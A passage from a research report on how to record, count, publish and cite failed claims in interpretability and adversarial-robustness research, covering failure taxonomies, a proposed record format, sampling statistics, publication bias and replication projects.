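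A precise limit can also leave out much of what people care about. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist small changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but robustness within the 8/255 limit doesn't guarantee robustness to fog. Similarly, a circuit claim that covers only 15 sentence templates may be easy to test but reveal little about how the model handles ordinary text.

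### Tuning to known failures

Once a test becomes standard, people can pass it without solving the underlying problem. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five warning signs might not catch every case of obfuscated gradients. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers nevertheless began treating a defence with none of the signs as free of the flaw. Popovic and colleagues showed that the absence of these signs isn't enough to conclude that.

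AutoAttack may have overestimated the robustness of one of the leaderboard's top models. The model uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's activations. Bunzel lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench's documentation lists it second, with 73.10%. For older models, the documentation gives the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation, so another attack probably reduced this model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

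A second MeanSparse model seems to have lost more robust accuracy. The original network's robust accuracy was 71.07%, and MeanSparse appeared to raise it to 72.08% when tested with AutoAttack. The documentation now lists the modified network at 68.94%, below the original. The original may not have been tested with the same stronger attack, so MeanSparse didn't necessarily make it worse, but the apparent improvement of one point is no longer convincing. Without the leaderboard's second column, few readers would have had reason to doubt that improvement.

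Attacks can also become too specialised. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers usually tried new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and that some attacks might already be tailored to them. To reduce this risk, AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), ranks attacks across models with different designs and levels of robustness.

As with software defects, the number of recorded failures depends on where people look. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and its case numbers had passed AML.CS0060 by July 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with 16 partner companies helped add more than 20 case studies, and MITRE had made it easier to submit them. The growth is therefore not evidence that attacks on AI systems nearly doubled. Of the 24 cases numbered 42 to 65,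 17 are researchers' exercises and 7 are real incidents.

Four consecutive cases in that group are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a single AI assistant, OpenClaw, within ten days in early 2026. The case studies don't show whether OpenClaw was unusually insecure or was attacked more because it was new and attracting attention. GPT-2 small would probably dominate a catalogue of circuit failures for a similar reason, since researchers have studied it more than almost any other model. The count of seven flawed defences at ICLR 2018 is easier to interpret because Athalye and colleagues also reported the two that didn't have the flaw.

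## What should one record contain, and how can many be added up?

To add up the failures of explanations, researchers have to describe each failure in the same way and report how many cases they tried. Several groups have proposed categories for what goes wrong in interpretability research. These are a useful starting point for a record, although most apply to papers, claims or research habits rather than individual counterexamples.

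### Four types of failure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four types, and a standard formula from statistics helps to separate the first two. As before, let $L_\mu(e)$ be the average error of an explanation $e$ over a set of questions, and $\mathcal{E}$ the class of explanations that the researchers allow. If their method returns the explanation $\hat e$, then

$$L_\mu(\hat e)=\min_{e\in\mathcal E}L_\mu(e)+\Big(L_\mu(\hat e)-\min_{e\in\mathcal E}L_\mu(e)\Big).$$

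- **Misspecification** makes the first term large. Even the best explanation in the class fits badly. A linear probe can't read $b$ from a memory that stores $a+0.1b$, however much data it gets.
- **Estimation error** makes the second term large. The class contains a better explanation, but the method missed it, perhaps because of a small sample or an unlucky random start.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
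- **Mismatch between measure and claim** means that $L_\mu$ measures something other than what the claim is about. A probe's accuracy, for example, doesn't measure whether the network computes the property.

Whether a failure counts as estimation error or misspecification can depend on the class. When GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the original 26-head circuit disagrees with it about 86% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' extended circuit disagrees about 25% of the time. If the class includes circuits of any size, at least 61 of those 86 percentage points are estimation error, because the class contains the better, extended circuit. But if the class includes only circuits as small as the original, some of the 61 points may be misspecification.

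Different types of counterexample can also look the same. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different features, which could be due to estimation error or non-identifiability. More data can help tell these apart, because it reduces estimation error but doesn't resolve non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well.

Méloux and colleagues further divide non-identifiability into two sources that need different remedies. The main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders is *underspecification*, which means that the class of explanations is too flexible and researchers should restrict it. For circuit searches, it is mainly *overdetermination*. A network has several routes that are each sufficient, so researchers need more kinds of intervention to distinguish them.

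Lan and colleagues take a more practical approach and list 14 pitfalls, each with advice for an auditor. Many fit one of the four types, although the matching below is this report's own.

| Type | Pitfalls | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Showing only favourable examples; relying on features from a single training run | Test random or complete samples and report negative cases; train several times |
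| Misspecification | No direct counterpart | – |
| Non-identifiability | Evidence that fits several explanations; spare circuits that compensate for an ablation | Test rival hypotheses; use several kinds of ablation |
| Mismatch | Mistaking a correlation for a cause; trusting automatic labels | Intervene on the network; compare with random networks |

Other pitfalls belong to more than one type. If the choice of altered prompt changes the result of activation patching, the sample may be too small, or several circuits may fit the results. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their entries overlap and suggest grouping them under a standard taxonomy.

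### Claims that go beyond their evidence

Mismatch between measure and claim is the problem on which the schemes agree most. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how common it is, using the three levels of evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the causal ladder:

1. *Association*: a probe can read a property from the activations.
2. *Intervention*: changing an activation changes the output.
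3. *Counterfactual*: on this particular run, the output would have been different if the activation had been different.

One study collected 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two levels, one for the method and one for the wording. For wording, "is decodable from" is level 1, "mediates" is level 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" is level 3. The gap is the wording's level minus the method's, or zero if the wording's level is lower. A paper that trains a probe (level 1) and concludes that the model "encodes" grammar (level 3) has a gap of two.

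Of the 185 claims that Joshi and colleagues could score, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5% had a gap. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it. Some of the wording may just be convention, since "the circuit" can mean the one that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 gaps that depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%.

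A gap between a claim's wording and what the method justifies doesn't make the finding false. In one of the papers Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate their coding, the researchers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Their method didn't justify such strong wording, but several independent groups replicated the findings. Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, with codes for success, partial success, failure and no evidence. They don't report the totals, so readers can't tell whether claims with a gap fail to replicate more often.

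Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Position*, looked for the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. One assumption behind activation patching, for instance, is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two did not, and both were about how methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

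At least one of Lin and Liu's codes is questionable. Wang and colleagues tested the completeness of their circuit by searching for sets of heads that would break its match with the model, and they found some. Yet Lin and Liu list completeness among the paper's assumptions and record no test that could have proved those assumptions wrong. They also write that the study patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. Readers can catch such mistakes more easily when each entry links to its evidence.

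### Do different people sort a failure the same way?

A category is useful for counting only if different people assign it to the same cases. The four types and the pitfall tables come with no figures on this agreement, but the other two schemes have some. The first three rows below give Krippendorff's alpha, and the last four give Cohen's kappa. Both measures run from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, but alpha can handle more than two coders.

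| Question | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which level of evidence does the method provide? | Seven language models | 0.66 |
| Which level does the wording imply? | Seven language models | 0.56 |
| How large is the gap? | Seven language models | 0.56 |
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Two people | 0.56 |
| Is there a test that could refute the assumptions? | Two people | 0.52 |
| Does a score stand in for the assumptions? | Two people | 0.43 |
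| Does the paper state its assumptions? | Two people | 0.26 |

Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the standard for the two levels, and the coding of wording fell below it. The disagreement affects their main result, since DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of the 186 claims and Mistral Large found one in 65.6%. These models also learned from overlapping text, so even when they agree, they could be making the same mistakes. People checked only 43 of the claims.

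Inconsistent definitions may be part of the problem. The coding instructions put "encodes" at level 3, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts "X encodes Y" at level 1. An author could pass the checklist with a sentence that the coders would score as two levels too strong.

The last four rows come from an extension of Lin and Liu's audit to 30 papers, in which the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They found no paper with a section on assumptions, but an abstract rarely shows which sections a paper has. The audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point because it included their main text.

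*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested a similar kind of sorting on language models' mistakes in mathematics problems. A language model checked each failure for evidence of each category, and a program then assigned the failure to the first category on its list that had any. Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category. Depending on the order of the list, the share assigned to one category, in which the model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it, ranged from 26% to 76%.

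Native speakers of the problems' languages agreed with the inspector on whether an answer was right (a kappa of 0.93) but hardly at all on whether a failure belonged in that category (0.09). The category did make sense to people, since two who judged the same answers agreed at 0.66, leaving out cases that the second person found unclear. When Beesetty gave the inspector the same instructions the people had, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

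A record should keep the failure separate from its type, because whether a circuit and a model chose different names can be computed, while the reason is often a judgement. The record should also allow more than one type, and each type needs a definition with an example. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, has two more rules worth copying. It adds a category only after at least two cases need it, and a change of category never changes the verdict on a case.

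### A proposed record

The following record is this report's own synthesis of ideas from these schemes with practices from software engineering and adversarial machine learning research.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim and source | The exact wording, where it appears, and whether it covers one model, many models, a method or networks in general |
| Model version | The model's name and the exact weights |
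| Scope | The inputs and interventions that the claim covers, or "not stated" |
| Settings | Metric, ablation, threshold, tolerance, prompts and code |
| Failing case | The simplest known input or intervention on which the prediction fails |
| Size of failure | The predicted and actual results, with something to compare them to |
| Controls | Null models, matched comparisons, and evidence that the test can detect a failure |
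| Search effort | How many cases the researchers tried, how they chose them, and how many passed |
| Type | One or more of the four types, or "unknown" |
| Status | Reported, reproduced, disputed, repaired or withdrawn |
| Authors' reply | A summary with a link, or "none entered" |

The comparison in the sixth field follows *Criterion M5 — Calibration* from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out standards for interpretability claims. Under this criterion, a score without context does not count as a result. The criterion calls for at least one published baseline for the same task and model. The site's *Case Studies* apply its standards to well-known claims and, like π-Base, distinguish "not tested" from a negative verdict.

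Here are three records filled in from failures described in earlier sections. The third is disputed.

| Field | A circuit and the model's mistakes | A probe for sentiment | A patch along an unused direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and source | 26 heads explain how the model identifies indirect objects (Wang and colleagues); one model | If a probe beats guessing, the network has learned the property; a common inference about a method, with no single source | If patching a direction changes the output as predicted, the network uses that direction; an inference about a method |
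| Model version | GPT-2 small | BERT-base-uncased | A toy network with output $y=r+2d$ |
| Scope | 15 sentence templates; whether it covers the model's mistakes is not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Settings | Average activations replace the other heads; the test is which of two names scores higher; no tolerance stated | Linear probe on each layer's average activations; 1,000 film-review sentences, ten-fold cross-validation | One direction patched from a run with $x=-1$ into a run with $x=1$ |
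| Failing case | Courtney gives a bone: the model answers "Courtney", the circuit "Sara" | Probes on random networks also beat guessing | The diagonal between $u$ and $d$ |
| Size of failure | Disagreement on about 750 of 884 wrong answers, against about 500 of 99,116 right ones | No layer of the trained model does significantly better than random networks | The output changes from 1 to −1, exactly as if the network used the diagonal |
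| Controls | 805 mistakes matched with right answers that were equally close: 14.8% agreement against 94.9% | 100 random networks | Patching $d$ alone changes nothing |
| Search effort | 100,000 prompts | Every layer of one model, on one dataset | One case, built by hand |
| Type | Estimation error; perhaps mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Status | Reported; partly repaired by 63 additions | Reported | Toy case follows from arithmetic; how often it happens in language models is disputed |
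| Authors' reply | None entered | No single author to ask | Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024): the definition of an illusion also rules out good explanations, and the real cases came from how the critics trained and evaluated their directions |

An argument about the first record would probably start with its scope field. A defender could call the failure out of scope, but would then have to accept the narrower claim that the circuit explains only how the model gets the answer right.

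The third record needs two statuses because the dispute is only about language models. Each language model case should have its own record and reply, so that a successful objection to one doesn't also remove the toy case.

### Counts need denominators

In the first record, the circuit fails to reproduce 85% of the mistakes and 0.5% of the right answers, a ratio of about 170. The raw number of failures, not divided by the number of answers of each kind, is only one and a half times as high for mistakes as for right answers.

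The same problem affects comparisons between circuits. Suppose a catalogue contains four of them:

| Circuit | Random prompts tried | Failures among them | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures found by targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 12 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 0 |
| D | 0 | – | None | 40 |

B has the fewest recorded failures and D the most, but neither has been tested much on random prompts. The evidence best supports A, despite its 12 failures. A catalogue that listed only failures would not show this, so researchers also need to enter the tests that a claim passed.

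The limits for A and B come from a short calculation. If a circuit fails on a proportion $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ independent random prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 prompts and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A circuit with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such samples. With one failure in $n$ prompts, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two, to about $6.3/n$.

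The limit applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. A limit based on a thousand prompts with start years from 1910 to 1950 doesn't apply to start years at the end of a century. The limit also covers only how often a circuit fails, not how badly.

Targeted searches can't supply a failure rate, because they focus on prompts that are likely to fail. If a search tries 5,000 prompts and 50 fail, that doesn't mean the circuit's failure rate is 1%, because a better search would have found more failures and a worse one fewer. The 12 failures of circuit A are also consistent with its limit of 0.3%. If its scope includes a million prompts, up to 3,000 could fail without exceeding that limit.

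A search can still show where to sample. Suppose it suggests that a circuit has trouble with kisses and necklaces, which appear in a quarter of all prompts. Researchers then draw 500 random prompts with those objects, of which 20 fail, and 500 without them, of which one fails. The failure rates are 4% and 0.2%, and weighting each by its share of all prompts gives

$$0.25\times 4\%+0.75\times 0.2\%=1.15\%.$$

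Simply dividing 21 failures by 1,000 prompts would give 2.1%, almost twice the true estimate, because half the sample came from the difficult quarter.

### When many failures are one failure

If one repair fixes two failures, they are probably duplicates. Zhang and colleagues corrected 107 mistakes by swapping in "snack", so those mistakes probably share a fault, and a catalogue should list them as one record with 107 examples. Until someone finds a repair, linking similar records is safer than merging them.

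Hidden duplicates can distort a result that seems to be based on a lot of data. Beesetty analysed 2,316 answers, but all came from eight basic problems, repeated with different numbers and in different languages. The inspector assigned the disputed category 1.81 times as often as native speakers did. Much of the excess came from one pair of problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations lacked an essential clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. Without that pair, the ratio was 1.17.

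Failures that aren't duplicates may still not be independent. Claims from one paper share authors, methods and writing habits, so ten claims from one paper carry less information than one claim from each of ten papers. To allow for this, Joshi and colleagues calculated their margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random instead of single claims. This gave a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%, which is as wide as a little over 100 independent claims would produce. Treating all 185 claims as independent would have given about 46% to 61%.

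Separate studies can depend on one another too. Much of the evidence about the indirect object circuit comes from one small model and the same sentence templates. Five studies that find a failure in that circuit are good evidence about it, but they aren't five pieces of evidence about circuits in general. For general conclusions, each circuit should count once, however many studies have tested it.

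Méloux and colleagues suggest combining studies through meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. They add that this has to account for differences in the questions, allowed explanations and experimental conditions. According to Mechanistic Validity, the indirect object circuit's faithfulness is 87% when averages replace the other heads and below 50% under other methods. An average of those figures wouldn't describe the result of any experiment. Researchers should pool only records with the same settings and report the differences between settings as a finding.

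Severity is harder to combine because researchers measure it on different scales. The earlier examples include a divergence of 8.83, a relative error of 20 and a reversed choice between two names, and no formula converts one into another. A simple approach is to keep the original measurement and add the answer to a yes-or-no question that applies to every study of the same task, such as whether the circuit and the model gave different answers. Researchers can then count the serious failures without averaging them with trivial ones.

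### Tests that were too weak to fail

Finding no failures is weak evidence if the test would probably have missed them. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a test with 50 random prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to 5%.

Weak tests can add up. If ten teams each try 50 random prompts on the same circuit with the same settings and find no failures, they have tried 500 prompts in total, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 6% to 0.6%. If all ten used the same 50 prompts, the limit is still 6%. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the catalogue stores the prompts.

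Comparisons with random networks can also use too few of them. With only 10, the p-value in the test of Méloux and colleagues can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so an entry of "no significant difference" should count as no evidence either way.

Testing more prompts doesn't help if the method can't detect the failure. For example, an ablation may have no effect because another component compensates, and this would happen however many prompts were tested. One way to check a method is to damage a known circuit on purpose, as in mutation testing, and see whether the method detects the damage. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial transformers, as a source of networks with known circuits.

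### Is it too early for standards?

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability should start standardising its records now, because the field is growing rapidly and a larger, more varied literature would be harder to organise later. Some researchers may object that the field is too young and that fixing the format now would restrict what people try. Lan and colleagues reply that they want drafts that the community keeps revising. They also argue that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last even if particular methods change quickly, just as good programming habits have outlived particular tools. Where a study can't follow a guideline for technical reasons, they would have auditors estimate the remaining uncertainty.

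The answers are convincing for most of the record, but not for the type of failure. The weights, prompts, metric and ablation are facts about an experiment, and recording them doesn't commit anyone to a theory. Lan and colleagues point to a precedent in biology, MIAME, which specifies the minimum information researchers should report about experiments on gene activity so that others can interpret and repeat them. Coders agreed only weakly on simpler questions than the type of a failure, so for now the type should be optional and easy to change.

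A second objection is that checklists give false assurance. Lan and colleagues accept the risk, and say that a standard should be one consideration among many and that passing an audit doesn't prove a study right. Their own invented example shows how easily an audit could miss a flaw. In it, researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to recognise possible heart attacks. The study passes checks on its data, prompts and baselines, and the auditors reproduce its main results. They notice only at the eighth step that the researchers measured the probability of the label "urgent" by itself. When the auditors compare "urgent" with a non-urgent label, several of the components have little or no effect, which an auditor with a seven-step checklist would have missed before approving the study.

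Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence for each item on a list. They tried it on a toy account of the indirect object circuit, which satisfied most items and fell short only on repeating the search from different starting points and exploring ties when removing components. The list has no item for whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, which is where the real circuit fails most often.

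The same objection applies to the sections on assumptions that Lin and Liu want papers to include, since authors could fill them with standard phrases. Lin and Liu propose giving reviewers guidance on telling substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but this leaves the problem for reviewers to solve.

A record of a counterexample is less exposed to this risk because it doesn't certify anything. Filling in all 11 fields makes a failure easier to check but doesn't improve the explanation. The danger is that readers may assume claims without records are sound, unless the catalogue also shows how many times each claim has been tested.

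## How could negative results be published, credited and cited?

A catalogue can contain only the failures that somebody writes up, and in most sciences researchers write up few of them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of this *publication bias*. Daniele Fanelli (2012) examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share with positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Journals aren't the only cause, since Annie Franco and colleagues (2014) found that researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

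A high share of positive results could also mean that scientists choose their hypotheses well. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Results were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted them, but of the 30 that didn't, only half had positive results. Authors may also save the format for riskier ideas, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

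In machine learning, a weak comparison can turn a negative result into a positive one. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of these, 93% reported outperforming standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. Suppose a network takes one second and a standard solver takes ten, but the solver was set to be far more accurate. If the solver needs only half a second to match the network's accuracy, the network is slower. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning nearly always wins.

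None of these studies covers interpretability, but probes that beat guessing and not random networks are a similar case.

### Review before the results

For a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for a better design while it's still possible to change it. If the editors approve the plan, they promise to publish the study whatever it finds. After the experiment, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they can't reject the paper because the result is negative.

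Peer Community in Registered Reports organises this kind of review independently of journals. Its editors sign their recommendations, and each recommendation has its own citation, so reviewing earns some visible credit. *Does familiarity really breed contempt?* (Yamada, 2024) recommended a replication of a psychology study a little over ten months after the replication's submission. That would be a long wait in interpretability, where an experiment may take an afternoon.

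AI conferences have tried something similar. NeurIPS, one of the largest, held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes these workshops as small initiatives and notes that AI venues don't currently require authors to register experiments in advance.

The main difficulty with preregistering a circuit study is that anyone can download GPT-2 small and run the experiment before registering a prediction. An editor could prevent this by choosing the random seed that generates the test prompts only after approving the plan. Researchers could still search for a circuit however they liked, since only the final test needs to be registered.

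For example, suppose a team registers the claim that the 26-head circuit reproduces at least 90% of GPT-2 small's mistakes on indirect objects. The model made 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts, so collecting 300 would take about 34,000 prompts. With 300 mistakes, chance can easily move the measured share by 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The team could therefore commit to treating a share above 94% as support for the claim, a share below 86% as refutation, and anything in between as inconclusive. The 15.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured would easily have refuted the claim. The plan should also include a deliberately damaged circuit as a control.

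The middle verdict guards against the common mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no meaningful effect. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) describes papers that make this mistake. Publishing more negative results would make the literature worse if many of them were really inconclusive.

### Where negative results appear now

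Researchers can already submit negative results to specialist workshops. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP and "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which covers machine learning ideas that unexpectedly failed, both started in 2020. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also point to the Reproducibility Challenge, which has run since 2018, and to a NeurIPS workshop that invited researchers to debunk common beliefs about deep learning. These outlets provide peer review and a citable paper, but a reader of the original claim has no particular reason to look there, and many useful failures are too small to fill a paper.

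Smaller results tend to appear on blogs and forums. Anthropic asks readers of *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says some of the material will probably never become papers. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports a test of a much simpler alternative to sparse autoencoders. The method sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with its cluster's average. It explained 72 to 87% of the variance, compared with over 90% for many autoencoders, and a version with an extra preprocessing step did about as well as ordinary autoencoders. Anyone reporting an autoencoder's score could compare it with these baselines, but they may not find the post.

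Replications of a single paper can be scattered across many places. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes notice concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations, and could partly control their own activations on request. A formal paper, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), tested how reliably models can identify such manipulations. On forums, *Introspection or confusion?* attributes the effect in small models to noise from the intervention, while *Introspection or entropy?*, another replication, partly agrees with Anthropic. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker control effect in a Google model. Someone who read only Lindsey's paper would not learn of any of this work.

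Companies can help by publishing outside assessments next to their own work. Anthropic has released commentaries on its findings from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose commentary includes an independent replication on an open model.

### A team that repeats other people's experiments

Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety studies, grew out of a forum post, *zroe1's Shortform*. In it, zroe1 reported trouble replicating several well-received papers, and estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One reader replied that they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this.

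The group's founder described its approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. Replicators write their own code from the paper's description, then look for problems such as a missing baseline or an effect that exists in only one family of models. If they can't reproduce the result, they contact the authors, because the mistake may be in the replication. If the two sides still disagree, the group publishes the authors' comment with the replication. The founder expected most replications to find that everything works, with at most a couple of very minor issues.

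The early results fit that expectation. Second Look Research's *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the original study. The group has also replicated work on whether models follow hints in a question and on Lindsey's claim about controlling activations.

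The last of these shows why the labels "replicated" and "failed" are often too crude, since it reproduced a measurement but made one interpretation of it less likely. Lindsey had asked models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the word's direction appeared in the activations. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* describes the same test on 14 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The replicators compared the results with a range of values for completely unrelated words, whereas Lindsey had mainly used zero as the baseline. The direction was stronger under "think" than under "don't think" in every model. But because even the smallest models showed the effect, and it had no clear trend by size, the replicators suspect that the instruction marks the text as important and that the models aren't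 monitoring their own thoughts.

Second Look Research lists no replications of circuits. It also selects papers partly by their influence and by whether they seem unlikely to replicate, so its failure rate won't represent the field's. Transparent Replications, a psychology project, avoids this problem by randomly choosing recent papers from top journals.

A correct negative result can also stop being true of newer models. *Filler tokens* are meaningless text, such as a count to 300, that comes before a model's answer and might let it do extra computation. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. The older finding still holds for the models studied,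 but the general claim that language models can't use filler tokens is now false.

Second Look Research wants to repeat suitable experiments whenever a major new model comes out, for up to $5,000 each. It planned to start in autumn 2026 with one part-time undergraduate. The team found that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering.

### Pages for claims

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could keep reviewing a claim for as long as anyone uses it. Ordinary peer review ends when a paper is published, but here people could keep adding failed replications, partial results and criticisms. A page on the linear representation hypothesis, for example, would collect the relevant experiments and the arguments now spread across forums, social media and private messages. Researchers could take over experiments that others had abandoned, and the site would list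 everyone who contributed.

The site would also trace what each claim depends on, down to particular experiments and figures. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to weigh the evidence and having people check the results.

That logic would need to distinguish claims that need all of their evidence from claims that need only some of it. Suppose a claim rests on two independent experiments, each with an 80% chance of being sound. If the claim needs both, its probability is $0.8^2=0.64$, and refuting either experiment leaves it without support. If either one is enough, the probability is $1-0.2^2=0.96$, and refuting one lowers it only to 0.80. A system that confused the two cases could discredit hundreds of papers after a single failure.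 For instance, a paper that uses an autoencoder to steer a model doesn't necessarily depend on the automated interpretability score that random networks can match.

Contributors would build up a public portfolio of reviews and replications, much as programmers do with code, which Lan and colleagues hope could serve as a kind of CV. But Lee points out that if hiring and promotion committees ignore work on failures, a new place to publish it won't relieve the pressure to produce positive results.

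Lan and colleagues presented the proposal at ACL, a major language-processing conference, in July 2026. They had no users yet and planned to test the idea through surveys and workshops. ARBOR, a project from David Bau's laboratory, already lets people post interpretability questions, share partial results and find collaborators, but it isn't designed for verifying published claims. Readers of Second Look Research's plan for reruns agreed that a website for tracking safety results was still missing, and one knew somebody working on it. There is thus no sign yet of a working register of failed interpretability claims.

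### Do people stop citing a paper that fails?

Publishing a negative result may do little to change how researchers cite the original claim. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) studied papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate received more citations than those that replicated, and the difference didn't shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the replication failure.

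Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology papers from a large replication project. Failed replications reduced citations to the original papers by about 5 to 9% relative to successful ones, an estimate not significantly different from zero. The failures may have had some effect, but a large one seems unlikely. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original paper also cited the replication.

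Even retracted papers often continue to receive approving citations, as Chauhan (2026) notes in *Dead Science Walking*. Some citations to a contradicted paper are reasonable, because the paper may have introduced a useful method or contain other results that still hold. But judging by the 3% figure, many authors seem either not to know about the replication or not to think it worth mentioning.

By the time a correction appears, people may also have acted on the original. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that linked high public debt to slow growth. Supporters of austerity in Europe cited it before other economists found missing data and errors in the calculations.

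### What a citation to a failure would need

A future paper that relies on the indirect object circuit might state that the circuit misses most of the model's mistakes and cite "record 147, version 2". That citation needs four things to be useful.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier | Readers can find the record after a website moves or a project ends |
| A version | Readers can see what the record contained at the time, even if someone has since disputed it |
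| A link to the exact claim | Readers don't assume that the whole paper is wrong |
| A notice with the original paper | Readers of the paper learn that the record exists |

The first two are easy. Zenodo, a free research archive, gives each upload a permanent identifier and each version its own. Security researchers have long used CVE numbers to refer to vulnerabilities. Transparent Replications numbers its reports and ties each one to a named paper.

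Linking to the exact claim takes more work because papers rarely number their claims, but the proposed record already includes the claim's wording and location. The register should also label how each record relates to the claim it cites. CiTO, a vocabulary for describing citations, includes relations such as "refutes", "disputes" and "supports", so software could separate a citation that builds on a circuit from one that reports its failure. Record 147 would be labelled as refuting the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, but not the claim that name mover heads copy names.

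The notice is hardest because it normally needs the authors' or publisher's agreement. Publishers issue corrections for errors, but a circuit may fail on new prompts even if the original experiment had no errors. A neutral line such as "Later tests of this claim: see record 147" would be easier to accept than a warning. Reference managers could also notify readers without anyone editing the paper. Zotero already uses the Retraction Watch database to warn people when a paper in their library has been retracted. A similar warning for circuits would need only an open register that such programs could read.

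### AI agents that check and produce research

AI agents could do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability studies by running their code as well as reading their reports. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same results, and whether the findings carry over to another model, new data or a related task.

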